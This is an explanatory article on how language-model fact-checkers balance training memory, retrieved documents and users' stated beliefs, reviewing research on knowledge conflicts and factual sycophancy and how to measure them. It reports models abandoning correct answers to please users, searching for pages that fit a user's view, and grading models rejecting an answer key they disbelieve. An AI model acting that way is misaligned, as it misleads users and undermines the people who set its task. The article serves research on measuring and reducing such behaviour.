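# User beliefs and retrieved evidence in fact-checking by language models

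## What are the sources that compete over a verdict?

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to assess whether a claim is true. It increasingly relies on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These are programs trained on a very large body of writing to continue a piece of text, which lets them answer questions in ordinary language. A model can judge many claims from what it learned in training, but training ends on some date and leaves gaps, so developers also connect the model to a search engine. The person asking about a claim often states a view on it too. A verdict can therefore rest on three sources: what the model learned in training, the documents the search found, and the user's stated view. When these sources disagree, the verdict depends on which one influences the model most.

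### From claim to verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into three stages: picking out a claim that needs checking, looking for evidence, and producing a verdict with a justification. In a conversation, the user has already picked the claim, as when someone writes that they are sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks the system to check.

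The system first needs a search query. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each claim as a yes-or-no question, which here would be "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" The system cuts the web pages it finds into short passages, and a ranking function scores each passage for relevance. The few highest-scoring passages go into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The model reads the claim and the passages together and generates its verdict. Retrieving documents before generating an answer in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

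The ranking step can make a source appear to support a claim it rejects. A search on the Great Wall can bring up NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005), where the agency wrote that the wall "certainly isn't visible from the Moon" and quoted the Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean: "No man-made object is visible at this scale." The same page describes how Leroy Chiao photographed small sections of the wall through a 180 mm lens from the International Space Station, which is in low Earth orbit, a tiny fraction of the way to the Moon. If the ranking function passes on only the paragraph about the photograph, the model gets a NASA text that seems to support the user.

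Newer systems let the model control these steps. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained a small model to choose whether to send a query, open a page, or stop and give a verdict. Each result is added to the prompt before the next choice, up to a limit of 30 tool calls, so what the model reads early affects what it looks for later. The system has four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". "Conflicting evidence" means that credible and relevant sources support each side, with no sufficient basis for deciding between them. "Not enough information" means that the search found too little to justify any other verdict, which does not make the claim false.

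"Supported" and "refuted" are deliberately weaker verdicts than "true" and "false". As Guo and colleagues explain, many systems never assess the evidence itself. They presuppose a trustworthy source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, and count a claim as correct if it agrees with that source. This is a large assumption on the open web. When Ge and colleagues searched for the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, one page reported it as news and another carried Pogba's denial.

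### Memory, evidence and belief

*Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can state when its prompt contains only the question. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, with no source attached. *Retrieved evidence* is text that a search system fetched and placed in the prompt for the model to use in judging the claim. A *user-stated belief* is a user's assertion, without supporting evidence, that the claim is true or false. Adding "I'm sure" expresses confidence but provides no evidence. A user who pastes in a newspaper article has in effect supplied a document.

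User beliefs and retrieved evidence both reach the model as words in one prompt, distinguished only by labels and phrases such as "the user believes" or "according to this web page". The model's memory is not in the prompt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the competition between memory and documents as a margin between two scores, one for the answer supported by the documents and one for the answer supported by memory. The model gives the answer with the higher score. Researchers can estimate the scores by running the model on the same question twice, once with the documents and once without them.

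A *knowledge conflict* occurs when two or more of the sources imply different answers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the term for a passage that contradicts what the model learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) uses it more broadly, for conflicts between the model's memory and anything supplied later, including user instructions and tool output. A conflict does not by itself show which source is right. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model that learned that Andy Jassy heads Amazon Web Services and is then given a document that names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. The model should follow the document because it is newer. But it should not follow a prompt containing the sentence "The capital of France is London", an example from *It's Not What You Say, It's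 How You Say It* (2026).

*Factual sycophancy* is a shift toward a user's unsupported false belief, relative to the answer the model would otherwise give. This definition follows *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which counts both beliefs stated in the first message and objections raised after the model has answered. The labelling instructions in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) are narrower. They require the assistant to take a position first and then abandon it under pushback, so a model that agreed about the Great Wall from the start would not count.

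The word "sycophancy" implies a motive, since a sycophant flatters to gain something. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define the behaviour as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that the usual tests never measure how people perceive the answers, and suggest plainer names such as "agreeableness bias". Defining sycophancy as a shift in the answer avoids this dispute, because it requires only comparing two answers and leaves the cause open.

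Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is correct. The model doesn't know the correct answer in advance, and it can be wrong when it follows a credible document or right when it follows an unsupported hunch.

### Eight cases

The model, the document and the user can each be right or wrong, which gives eight cases. Every row of the table uses the same false claim, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The correct verdict is therefore always "refuted", and a source is "right" if it contradicts the claim. The user doubts the claim in cases 1 to 4 and believes it in cases 5 to 8.

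| Case | User | Document | Memory | What a good checker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | Returns "refuted" and cites the page |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | Gives up its memory because of the page's evidence, and returns "refuted" |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | Asks what the page rests on and searches for a better one before it returns "refuted" |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | Takes the user's doubt as a reason to search again, though not as proof |
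| 5 | wrong | right | right | Returns "refuted" and explains the mistake to the user |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | Follows the page against both the user and its own memory |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | right | Does not count user and page as two votes; asks what the page rests on and searches again |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Searches again if the page looks weak; otherwise errs without fault |

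When the user is sure about the Moon and their search turns up the NASA page, the situation is case 5 if the model has the right answer in memory and case 6 if it has the myth. If the model has no answer in memory, only the page contradicts the user.

The wrong document in this example is realistic. According to Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?*, a 1932 Ripley's Believe It or Not! cartoon already presented the wall as the only human work visible from the Moon. People have repeated the claim ever since, so the three sources may not err independently. The user may have heard the myth from someone who read it on a page like the one the search returns, and the model may have learned it from the same pages in training. For popular misconceptions, Case 8 is probably more common than a calculation from separate error rates would suggest.

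A fact-checker that always trusts the document fails in cases 3, 4, 7 and 8, where the document is wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give the example of a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. The answer was faithful to its source, a joke in a forum thread. A fact-checker that never trusts the user does better in the familiar case of a confident user with a false belief. But in case 4 only the user is right, so ignoring the user removes the only hint of an error. A fact-checker that goes further and always contradicts the user fails in all four cases where the user is right.

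For a claim that is either true or false, any rule that looks only at which sources agree and always gives an answer, including majority voting, gets half of the eight cases wrong. The cases form four pairs, and the two cases in each pair have the same pattern of agreement. In cases 4 and 5, for example, the user disagrees with the document and the model, but the user is right in case 4 and wrong in case 5. The rule must treat both cases alike, so it gets one right and the other wrong. The same goes for the other three pairs. Cases 4 and 5 differ in the quality of the support, which is a cartoon caption in one and the testimony of an astronaut who stood on the Moon in the other.

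Not every case is equally common, of course, and a rule can be good enough where its failures are rare. Pham Van and Tran work this out for the two-source contest of document and memory. Score an answer +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the system abstains, and let π be the share of documents that are right. A fixed rule then has the expected score

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

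where S(1) is its average score on right documents and S(0) its average on wrong ones. This is a straight line. For "always follow the document" it comes to 2π − 1, which is 0.8 when nine documents in ten are right and −0.2 when four in ten are. Suppose that memory is right on 60% of claims whatever the documents are like. "Always follow memory" then scores a flat 0.2, which is worse than following the documents if more than 60% of them are right and better if fewer are. Someone who knows π can pick the better line at every point, and no single fixed rule can match that over the whole range.

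In their alternative, the log-odds that the document is right and memory is wrong are the sum of a prior, which reflects how reliable the two have been in similar conflicts, and any evidence in the present case that favours one over the other. The size of the disagreement is not evidence for either side if it would be equally large whichever was mistaken. A user's belief could be another term in the sum. This term would usually be small, but there is no principled reason to set it to zero, since some users know the subject.

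### Two lines of research

Two lines of research led to the three sources. In one, Longpre and colleagues (2021) tested what a model does when a document contradicts what it has memorised. They took a question such as whom the United States fought in the First World War, found a passage that gave the answer, and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout. The model was supposed to answer "Taiwan", even though that is false, because the test was whether it used the passage or recited what it had memorised.

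The other line of research set the model's memory against the user's view. Sharma and colleagues trace the idea to Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 raised the possibility that training on human ratings would produce wrong answers that please the raters. The tests began in 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues had models write large numbers of questions in which a user reveals a view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) treats this method as the start of sycophancy measurement. The questions concerned politics, philosophy and research opinions, where no answer is correct. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to plain facts, with a self-described professor of mathematics who agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446. Sharma and colleagues used milder prompts on general-knowledge questions, in which the user suggests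 an answer but is "really not sure". On these factual questions, a model failed by giving up a correct answer.

The first line of research criticized models for relying on memory over the prompt, while the second criticized them for abandoning memory because of the prompt. Each was consistent because it tested only one outside source and decided in advance whether models should follow it, as with the document, or resist it, as with the mistaken user. A model that followed whatever the prompt contained would have done well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

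*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two outside sources by placing a passage from the user and a contradicting passage from a database in one prompt. It gives some possible reasons why this comparison had not been made sooner. Work on knowledge conflict had treated outside information as coming from a database and overlooked that it may come from the user, while work on sycophancy often had the user as the only source. Prompts had also grown long enough for users to type in detailed background. The users in this study supplied whole passages, though, rather than just stating a belief. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) then introduced what it describes as the first framework for all three sources, the model's own knowledge, the user and the document. It recorded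 whether the model's unaided answer was right, and varied whether the user and the document were each right, wrong or absent.

### Search and judgement

A user's belief can affect a verdict at two points. One is the judgement, when the model weighs the belief and the passages. The table describes this point, and most of the research concerns it.

The user's belief can also have an effect earlier, during the search. A system that receives "I'm sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" may search with a neutral question or with something like "why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", and the two queries can return different pages. Batzner and colleagues count retrieval systems' tendency to favour documents that share the query's perspective as a form of sycophancy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a related failure called retrieval-level sycophancy,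 in which the system takes the user's version of events as given, searches for material that fits it and assembles an answer from that material. In the Great Wall example, this would turn case 5 into case 7. A page repeating the myth would replace the NASA page in the prompt, and a model that followed its document exactly would return the user's own belief with a citation.

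## How can a test tell deference to the user from a justified change of answer?

Suppose a user is sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the search returns a NASA page that says it isn't, and the model still gives the verdict "supported". The user's belief may have swayed the model, or the model may have learned the myth in training, in which case it would have given anyone the same verdict. It may also have misread the page, or its answers may vary from run to run and this one happened to be wrong. A single conversation can't show which explanation is right, so a tester has to give the model the same claim several times and change one part of the prompt at a time.

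### The prompts to compare

The basic comparison uses four prompts: the claim alone, the claim with the user's belief, the claim with a document, and the claim with both. In a hypothetical set of false claims, a model returns "refuted" 70% of the time when it sees only the claim. A user's mistaken belief lowers that to 40%, a good document raises it to 95%, and the two together give 85%. The belief therefore lowers the rate by 30 points without a document and by 10 points with one. A tester who skipped the document-only prompt might compare 85% with 70% and conclude that the belief did no harm. Without the belief-only prompt, the tester could not tell how much the document reduced the belief's effect. Without the claim-only prompt, the tester could not tell whether the model changed a correct answer or never had one.

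Each source should be right in some prompts and wrong in others. If the users in a test are always wrong, a model that ignores or contradicts all of them gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues varied the user and the document in this way in their three-source experiments, which required 13 prompts. These covered nine combinations of right, wrong and absent, with the four that contain both sources run in both orders. The order matters because a model may favor whichever statement comes last. If that were always the document, the model would appear to trust documents.

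When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues also ran each prompt again with the two answers swapped, in case one was more plausible than the other.

Small differences in wording can spoil the comparison. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues that compares objections raised before the model answers with objections raised afterwards. The early objections always named an alternative answer, while the mildest late ones only told the model that it was wrong. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer alone raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When the early and late objections both named an answer, Gupta and colleagues found that the effect previously attributed to timing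 reversed in three of their five tests.

The user's belief must also come without evidence, since evidence could justify the change of answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had two models screen every prompt for new information about the claim and dropped any prompt that either model flagged. Another control keeps the opinion and changes who holds it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compared prompts with no opinion, a third person's opinion, and the same opinion held by the user. The difference between the model's responses to the last two shows how much it matters that the opinion is the user's.

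### Answers that change by chance

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Suppose a model returns "refuted" for some claim in 80% of runs and "supported" in 20%. If the runs are independent, two runs will give different verdicts 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), even with no user involved. After a run that gave "supported", the next has an 80% chance of differing. A tester who collected wrong first answers and then had a user state the right one would therefore see many corrections that running the original prompt again would have produced anyway.

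A test can separate the two by repeating the run without the user's belief. If the belief comes in the first message, the tester runs the claim alone. If it comes as an objection to an answer, the tester keeps the conversation up to that answer and asks again without the objection. Huang and Zhang (2026) took the second approach in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed each conversation with and without one line from the user, and took the difference in the share of answers that changed as the effect of that line. Even without the line, as many as 26% of answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, changed on the longer arithmetic problems.

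The repeat run has to be carried out, because a calculation like the one above would overstate how often answers change by chance. The model's first answer is still in the conversation, so the model tends to repeat it. Huang and Zhang found that answers to moral questions changed far less often than they would have if each answer had been drawn independently.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of how models respond to the stated answers of others, measured how often models lost a correct answer under different conditions. They lost it in 10.3% of cases when the question was repeated, in 19.7% in a control for the length of the added text, and in 66.5% after a wrong assertion with no stated source. So roughly 15% to 30% of the losses after the assertion would probably have happened without it, and a test that doesn't correct for them can overstate deference.

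A tester can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word. But Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that switches to the user's answer in 20% of sampled answers would appear never to switch, because its most probable response is to keep its original answer. They instead sampled 20 answers per question.

### Flip rate, yielding and updating

The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change after the tester adds a belief, an objection or a document. It does not distinguish corrections from capitulations. SycEval therefore calls a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one "regressive" and the reverse "progressive". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which traces sycophancy through the stages of training, uses only the regressive rate from SycEval, on the grounds that a change to the correct answer is not clearly an error.

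This still leaves out what prompted the change. *Unsupported yielding* is giving up a correct answer after the user disagrees without offering new information. *Rational updating* is correcting a wrong answer after relevant evidence arrives. The terms come from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, who give each rate its own denominator:

yielding rate = correct answers abandoned after an unsupported objection ÷ answers correct at first

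updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ answers wrong at first

Some changes fall outside both rates. An objection without evidence can lead a model to recheck its work and find a mistake, and a misleading document can lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Li and colleagues use a similar pair of rates for their three sources. *PAR+*, the correct parametric adherence rate, is how often the model keeps an answer it gets right on its own when a source asserts a wrong one. *SDR+*, the correct source deference rate, is how often the model adopts a source's correct answer to a question it gets wrong on its own. They calculate both rates from prompts with one outside source and use a regression for prompts with two.

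Suppose four models each judge 100 claims, and on its own each gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A source then asserts the wrong answer on the 60 claims the model got right and the right answer on the 40 it got wrong. The labels in the first column are Li and colleagues' names for the four combinations of high and low rates, with 50% as the dividing line.

| Model | Correct answers kept (PAR+) | Wrong answers corrected (SDR+) | Flip rate | Correct at the end |
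|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0% | 60 |
| Impressionable | 0 of 60 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 100% | 40 |
| Selective | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 45% | 75 |
| Unreliable | 15 of 60 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 45% | 15 |

The rigid model never changes its answer, so it scores perfectly on PAR+ and zero on SDR+. It would rank first on a test in which the source was always wrong. The selective and unreliable models have the same flip rate, although the selective model ends with 75 correct answers and the unreliable model with 15.

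When the source is a user who asserts a wrong answer, PAR+ is 100% minus the rate of unsupported yielding. SDR+ is not the same as rational updating, however, because a model can raise it by accepting a correct statement without seeing any evidence. The simplest assertions in Li and colleagues' prompts were bare statements of this kind, such as "The answer is bank, documents say."

The two rates also come from different questions, and the ones a model gets wrong on its own are probably harder. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), unanimously wrong peers increased the loss of correct answers from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimously correct peers increased corrections only from 32.7% to 51.5%. The paper notes that question difficulty may explain some of this gap. The same caution applies to comparisons between models, since a stronger model gets fewer questions wrong, and those questions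 are probably harder.

### How far should the answer move?

All these rates use the true answer to classify a change. Shapira and colleagues instead judge a change by the support available at the time, which can lead to a different judgement. Suppose two models switch to "supported" on a claim that later proves true, one because the user was sure and the other because a document quoted the official record. Scoring by outcome gives them equal credit, although the first would have switched just as readily if the user had been wrong.

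Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far an answer should move. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A user says it is true, and users are twice as likely to say so when a claim is true as when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Then a document contradicts the claim, and such a document is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is false as if it is true. Its likelihood ratio is 1/20, so the odds fall to 2 to 180, a probability of 1.1%.

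With the document alone, the probability would have been about 0.55%. The user's word still counts as evidence and doubles that probability, but the result is far too low to change the verdict. The order of the user's word and the document makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same result both ways. If a model's final answer depends on which came first, the model has departed from this standard in at least one of the two orders.

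When a model is unsure of a claim, a user's unsupported belief can justify changing the verdict. For example, the same user's word raises a claim's probability from 40% to 57%. Some of the flips that a test counts as yielding may therefore be reasonable. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion moved models about 40 points more on questions where a model's repeated answers were split than on questions where they always agreed. A reasonable reasoner would show a similar pattern. But they also found sizeable movement on questions where all 21 of a model's initial answers had agreed, including 17.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5, which is harder to defend as a response to one person's opinion.

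Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the user's statement and the document are independent, given whether the claim is true. This assumption can fail for a popular myth if the user learned it from the same page that the search returned. Multiplying would then count the page twice. The second ratio should instead compare how probable the page is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false, taking the user's statement as given in both cases. That ratio could be close to 1.

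A more basic objection is that nobody knows these ratios in an ordinary conversation. Shapira and colleagues accept this, and treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging an update without assuming that models reason this way. One way around the problem is to choose claims on which the user's word should carry almost no information. Botas and colleagues picked claims on which users were very unlikely to have evidence that the model lacked. This assumes a ratio close to 1, so any movement toward the user counts as deference. Another way is to put the source's reliability in the prompt, as Shapira and colleagues did with accuracy rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. On a true-or-false claim, if the source is equally accurate on true and false claims, these rates correspond to likelihood ratios of 1/4, 1 and 9. A source that is right half the time should not move the model, and one that is right 20% of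 the time should move it away from the source's answer.

Atwell and colleagues instead get the ratios from the model. They ask it how probable an outcome is, how probable a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how probable the outcome is given the evidence. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate from the other answers what the last one should have been. The test doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works on moral and other disputed questions. But it checks only whether the model's probabilities are consistent, and a consistent model can still be badly wrong. Their standard is also calculated from the evidence alone, so it does not change when the user states an opinion, even though they argue that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. In models that reacted too weakly to the evidence, the user's opinion often happened to bring the answer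 closer to the standard, which Atwell and colleagues call being right for the wrong reason.

Over many claims, a checker that accurately judges how much to trust users and documents will be right more often than one that does not. A single correct verdict is only weak evidence that a checker judges this well.

### Letters, log-odds and free text

Many tests have the model choose an option by its letter. This makes scoring exact but misses any change that does not alter the choice. In the Bayes example, the user raised the claim's probability from 10% to 18%, but the answer is "refuted" at both figures.

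Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, capture such movement. Bayes' rule becomes addition on this scale, so the user's word adds 0.69 and the document subtracts 3.0 whatever the starting probability, whereas the change in percentage points depends on where it starts. Botas and colleagues compare a rise from 50% to 55% with a rise from 95% to 99%. The second is smaller in percentage points but about eight times as large in log-odds, and would take much stronger evidence. Log-odds can exaggerate practical importance, though. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is even larger in log-odds, but a person reading the verdict would never notice it.

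The test also needs a way to measure the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues used the scores that the model assigns to each answer letter, but some developers do not release these scores. Atwell and colleagues asked the models to state a percentage, and the results depended on how they asked. GPT-4o mini's average departure from Bayes' rule was 0.197 when they asked for a probability directly and 0.420 when they asked how often it would give a certain answer in ten attempts. A stated percentage may also differ from the confidence the same model conveys in ordinary prose.

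Asking for a short answer can also affect how often a model gives in to an objection. In one multiple-choice test by Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave in 59.5% of the time when the objection had no instruction about format, and 80.1% of the time when it included an instruction to reply with a single letter.

Huang and Zhang found that pressure from a user pushed models toward answering "no" to yes-or-no questions, regardless of what "no" meant. On arithmetic problems, the shift averaged 13.5 points when the user expressed a fairly confident opinion and 19.5 points when the user expressed a certain one. This bias could also affect fact-checking, where "supported" and "refuted" are close to yes and no. A drift toward "no" would hide some of the model's deference when the user insists that a false claim is true, and would look like deference when the user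 denies a true claim. A tester can ask both whether the claim is true and whether it is false, then average the results. Huang and Zhang warn that this fully removes the bias only if the bias affects both questions equally.

Free text is closest to what users read, and it can show how a model reached its new answer. When Huang and Zhang asked the arithmetic questions again without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies. That share rose to between 70% and 91% under most of the politely worded objections, and the great majority of the recalculated answers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, a difference that a flip rate would not capture.

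Free-text replies can also reveal partial agreement. A model might reply that the wall is probably not visible from the Moon, but that the user has a point because it is so large. A letter score would record "refuted" and miss the concession. The Pander Score measures such concessions by having other models estimate how strongly the user's message and the reply each support the claim. The score is the slope of the reply's support against the user's, in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the reply moves, on average, a fifth as far as the user's stance. A model that never changes its mind would also do well on this measure, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge.

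The drawback of free text is that a person, or more often another model, has to interpret it. The judge's estimates of support in the replies correlated with the human consensus at 0.77. When Botas and colleagues switched judges, the rankings of models changed little, but the scores themselves did change. On prompts that assigned a task, one judge scored every model 6 to 34 points higher than the other did.

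A model can change its verdict from "refuted" to "conflicting evidence" without fully adopting the user's view that a claim is true. Scoring each verdict as right or wrong treats this partial change as no better than a full switch to "supported", while counting only full switches misses it. One solution is to place the verdicts on an ordered scale and penalise larger errors more, as the ranked probability score does.

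## When does a model give up what it knows for a single outside source?

Researchers first tested models with a single outside source by giving them documents, and the results seemed to contradict one another. In early document experiments, models often ignored a document that disagreed with their memory, but in later ones they accepted almost any well-written document.

### A document against memory

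Longpre and colleagues ran their name-swapping test on T5, an older Google model, which they trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage. After they swapped the answer in the passage, a model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

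Much of this memory came from the extra training. When the Natural Questions model gave either the old or the new answer, it gave the old one 27.1% of the time if that answer had appeared in its training questions, and 1.5% of the time if it had not. A model also relied more on memory after training on poor search results, which often lacked the answer.

The altered passages could also be strange. One named Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, as the guardian of the gates of heaven. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models ignored such passages because they were incoherent. For example, ChatGPT still answered Washington when a sentence called London the capital of the USA but then mentioned the Washington Monument. So the researchers had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting false answers. One called Néma, a town in Mauritania,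 the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a government website and a royal palace as proof. Models that had resisted the swapped names usually accepted a single passage of this kind, even though the researchers had removed questions on which a model's memory was unstable.

The models relied on their memory much more often when another passage supported it. The figures below are for GPT-4 on one set of questions and exclude cases where it answered "uncertain".

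| Passages supporting memory | Passages against memory | GPT-4 kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The even splits are weak evidence for it, because equally strong passages on both sides cancel out under Bayes' rule and leave the model with its original view. The case with one supporting passage and two opposing ones is stronger evidence. If every passage carried the same independent weight, this mix should have the same effect as a single opposing passage. Yet GPT-4 kept its answer half the time when given the mix, while models usually adopted the answer in a lone opposing passage. A supporting passage therefore seems to have counted for more than an opposing one, possibly because the supporting text included the model's own written account of what it remembered.

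The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. When given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, Llama2-7B, a small open model, kept its answer 33.3% of the time if the supporting passage came first and 82.8% if it came last. The order hardly affected GPT-4. Mixed evidence is common in real searches. Liu and Roth cite a study in which 25% of unambiguous factual questions brought up conflicting evidence on Google.

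### Confidence, plausibility and real documents

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how far the document departed from the truth, whereas those experiments varied only whether it contradicted the model. The study used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and altered the answer in the accompanying document by different amounts. Some numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and names ranged from a near match to an obvious joke. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and the Claude Opus of that time did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both models adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time.

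Models adopted an altered value from a document less often when the value was less plausible. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The model's confidence also mattered. Wu and colleagues measured it as the probability that the model assigned to its own answer without a document. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete certainty would lower the chance by only 45 points, so a confident model could still follow a wrong document quite often.

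The rest of the prompt also affected the results. GPT-4 followed the document less when prompted to use its own judgement than when prompted to rely strictly on the text. Adding four related documents cut GPT-4o's adoption of wrong answers from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its adoption of right answers fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. The same change reduced Claude Opus's adoption of right answers more than its adoption of wrong ones, by 12 points compared with 5.

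All of these tests used documents that the researchers had at least partly falsified or invented. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead took questions that a model got wrong from memory and gave it a genuine passage containing the right answer. Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. In about a fifth of cases, they misread the passage and gave a different wrong answer.

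The models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if the passage mentioned it. For a question about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model's answer from memory was Beyoncé, while the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues then added the model's wrong answer to the prompt, after the passage and under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%. A user who states a false belief also puts a wrong answer into the prompt, so some of what looks like deference to the user may come from the mere mention of that answer.

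### Why the studies seemed to disagree

The four studies differ in whether the model was right to begin with and in what kind of document it received.

| Study | Model's first answer | Document | How often the model kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Right | Real passage with the answer swapped | Up to 20% or 75%, depending on the training questions |
| Xie and colleagues | Right or wrong, but stable | Passages written by a model | GPT-4: 8.9% against two passages, 65.4% with one on each side |
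| Wu and colleagues | Right | Real document with the answer altered, slightly or absurdly | 21% (Llama-3) to 59% (Claude Opus) |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Wrong | Unaltered real passage | 0.1% to 6.2% |

The quality of the document explains part of the difference. Xie and colleagues showed this most directly by giving the same models both passages with swapped names and coherent passages. The models also differed, since T5 had trained on the kind of question it was tested on, while the later studies used general-purpose models.

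The choice of questions probably matters as much. Kortukov and colleagues used only questions that the model had got wrong, and a model is likely to be less sure of those. Their low figures therefore don't show that a model would give up a well-known, correct answer just as easily. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o followed 90% of the right documents and 61% of the wrong ones, a similar gap within a single study. Some of that gap must come from the absurd values in some of the wrong documents.

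A model that gives up what it knows for an outside source may also fail to mention the conflict. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) altered passages that GPT-3.5 had written from memory and asked the model whether they conflicted with what it knew. It reported 14.4% of the conflicts when asked directly and 63.9% when told to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a passage agrees with a model's memory just because the model reports no conflict.

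### Judges that reject the answer key

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. The grader, or judge, receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must grade the candidate by whether it agrees with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested how 13 models do this when the reference contradicts what they know. The study replaced the correct references in four sets of questions with wrong ones, then had each model grade one candidate that matched the new reference and one that matched the original.

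For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the study changed the reference answer from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor. The candidate answer was also Bing Russell, so the judge should have marked it correct. Instead, it marked the answer incorrect on the grounds that the right answer was Shere Khan.

When the new references were random answers of the same type, such as one person's name for another's, GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 96.5% to about 59%. It still correctly rejected most candidates that contradicted the new reference, but it accepted only 26.8% of those that matched it. When the study instead used a judge's own wrong answer to a question as the reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The models could evidently do the task, but failed at it when they disbelieved the reference.

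This result seems to conflict with the finding that models accept a lone false document, probably because a reference is a bare answer with no supporting text, and a random one is often absurd. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions fell by 13 points with plausible wrong references, compared with 37 points with random ones. *ClashEval* found the same difference between plausible and implausible values.

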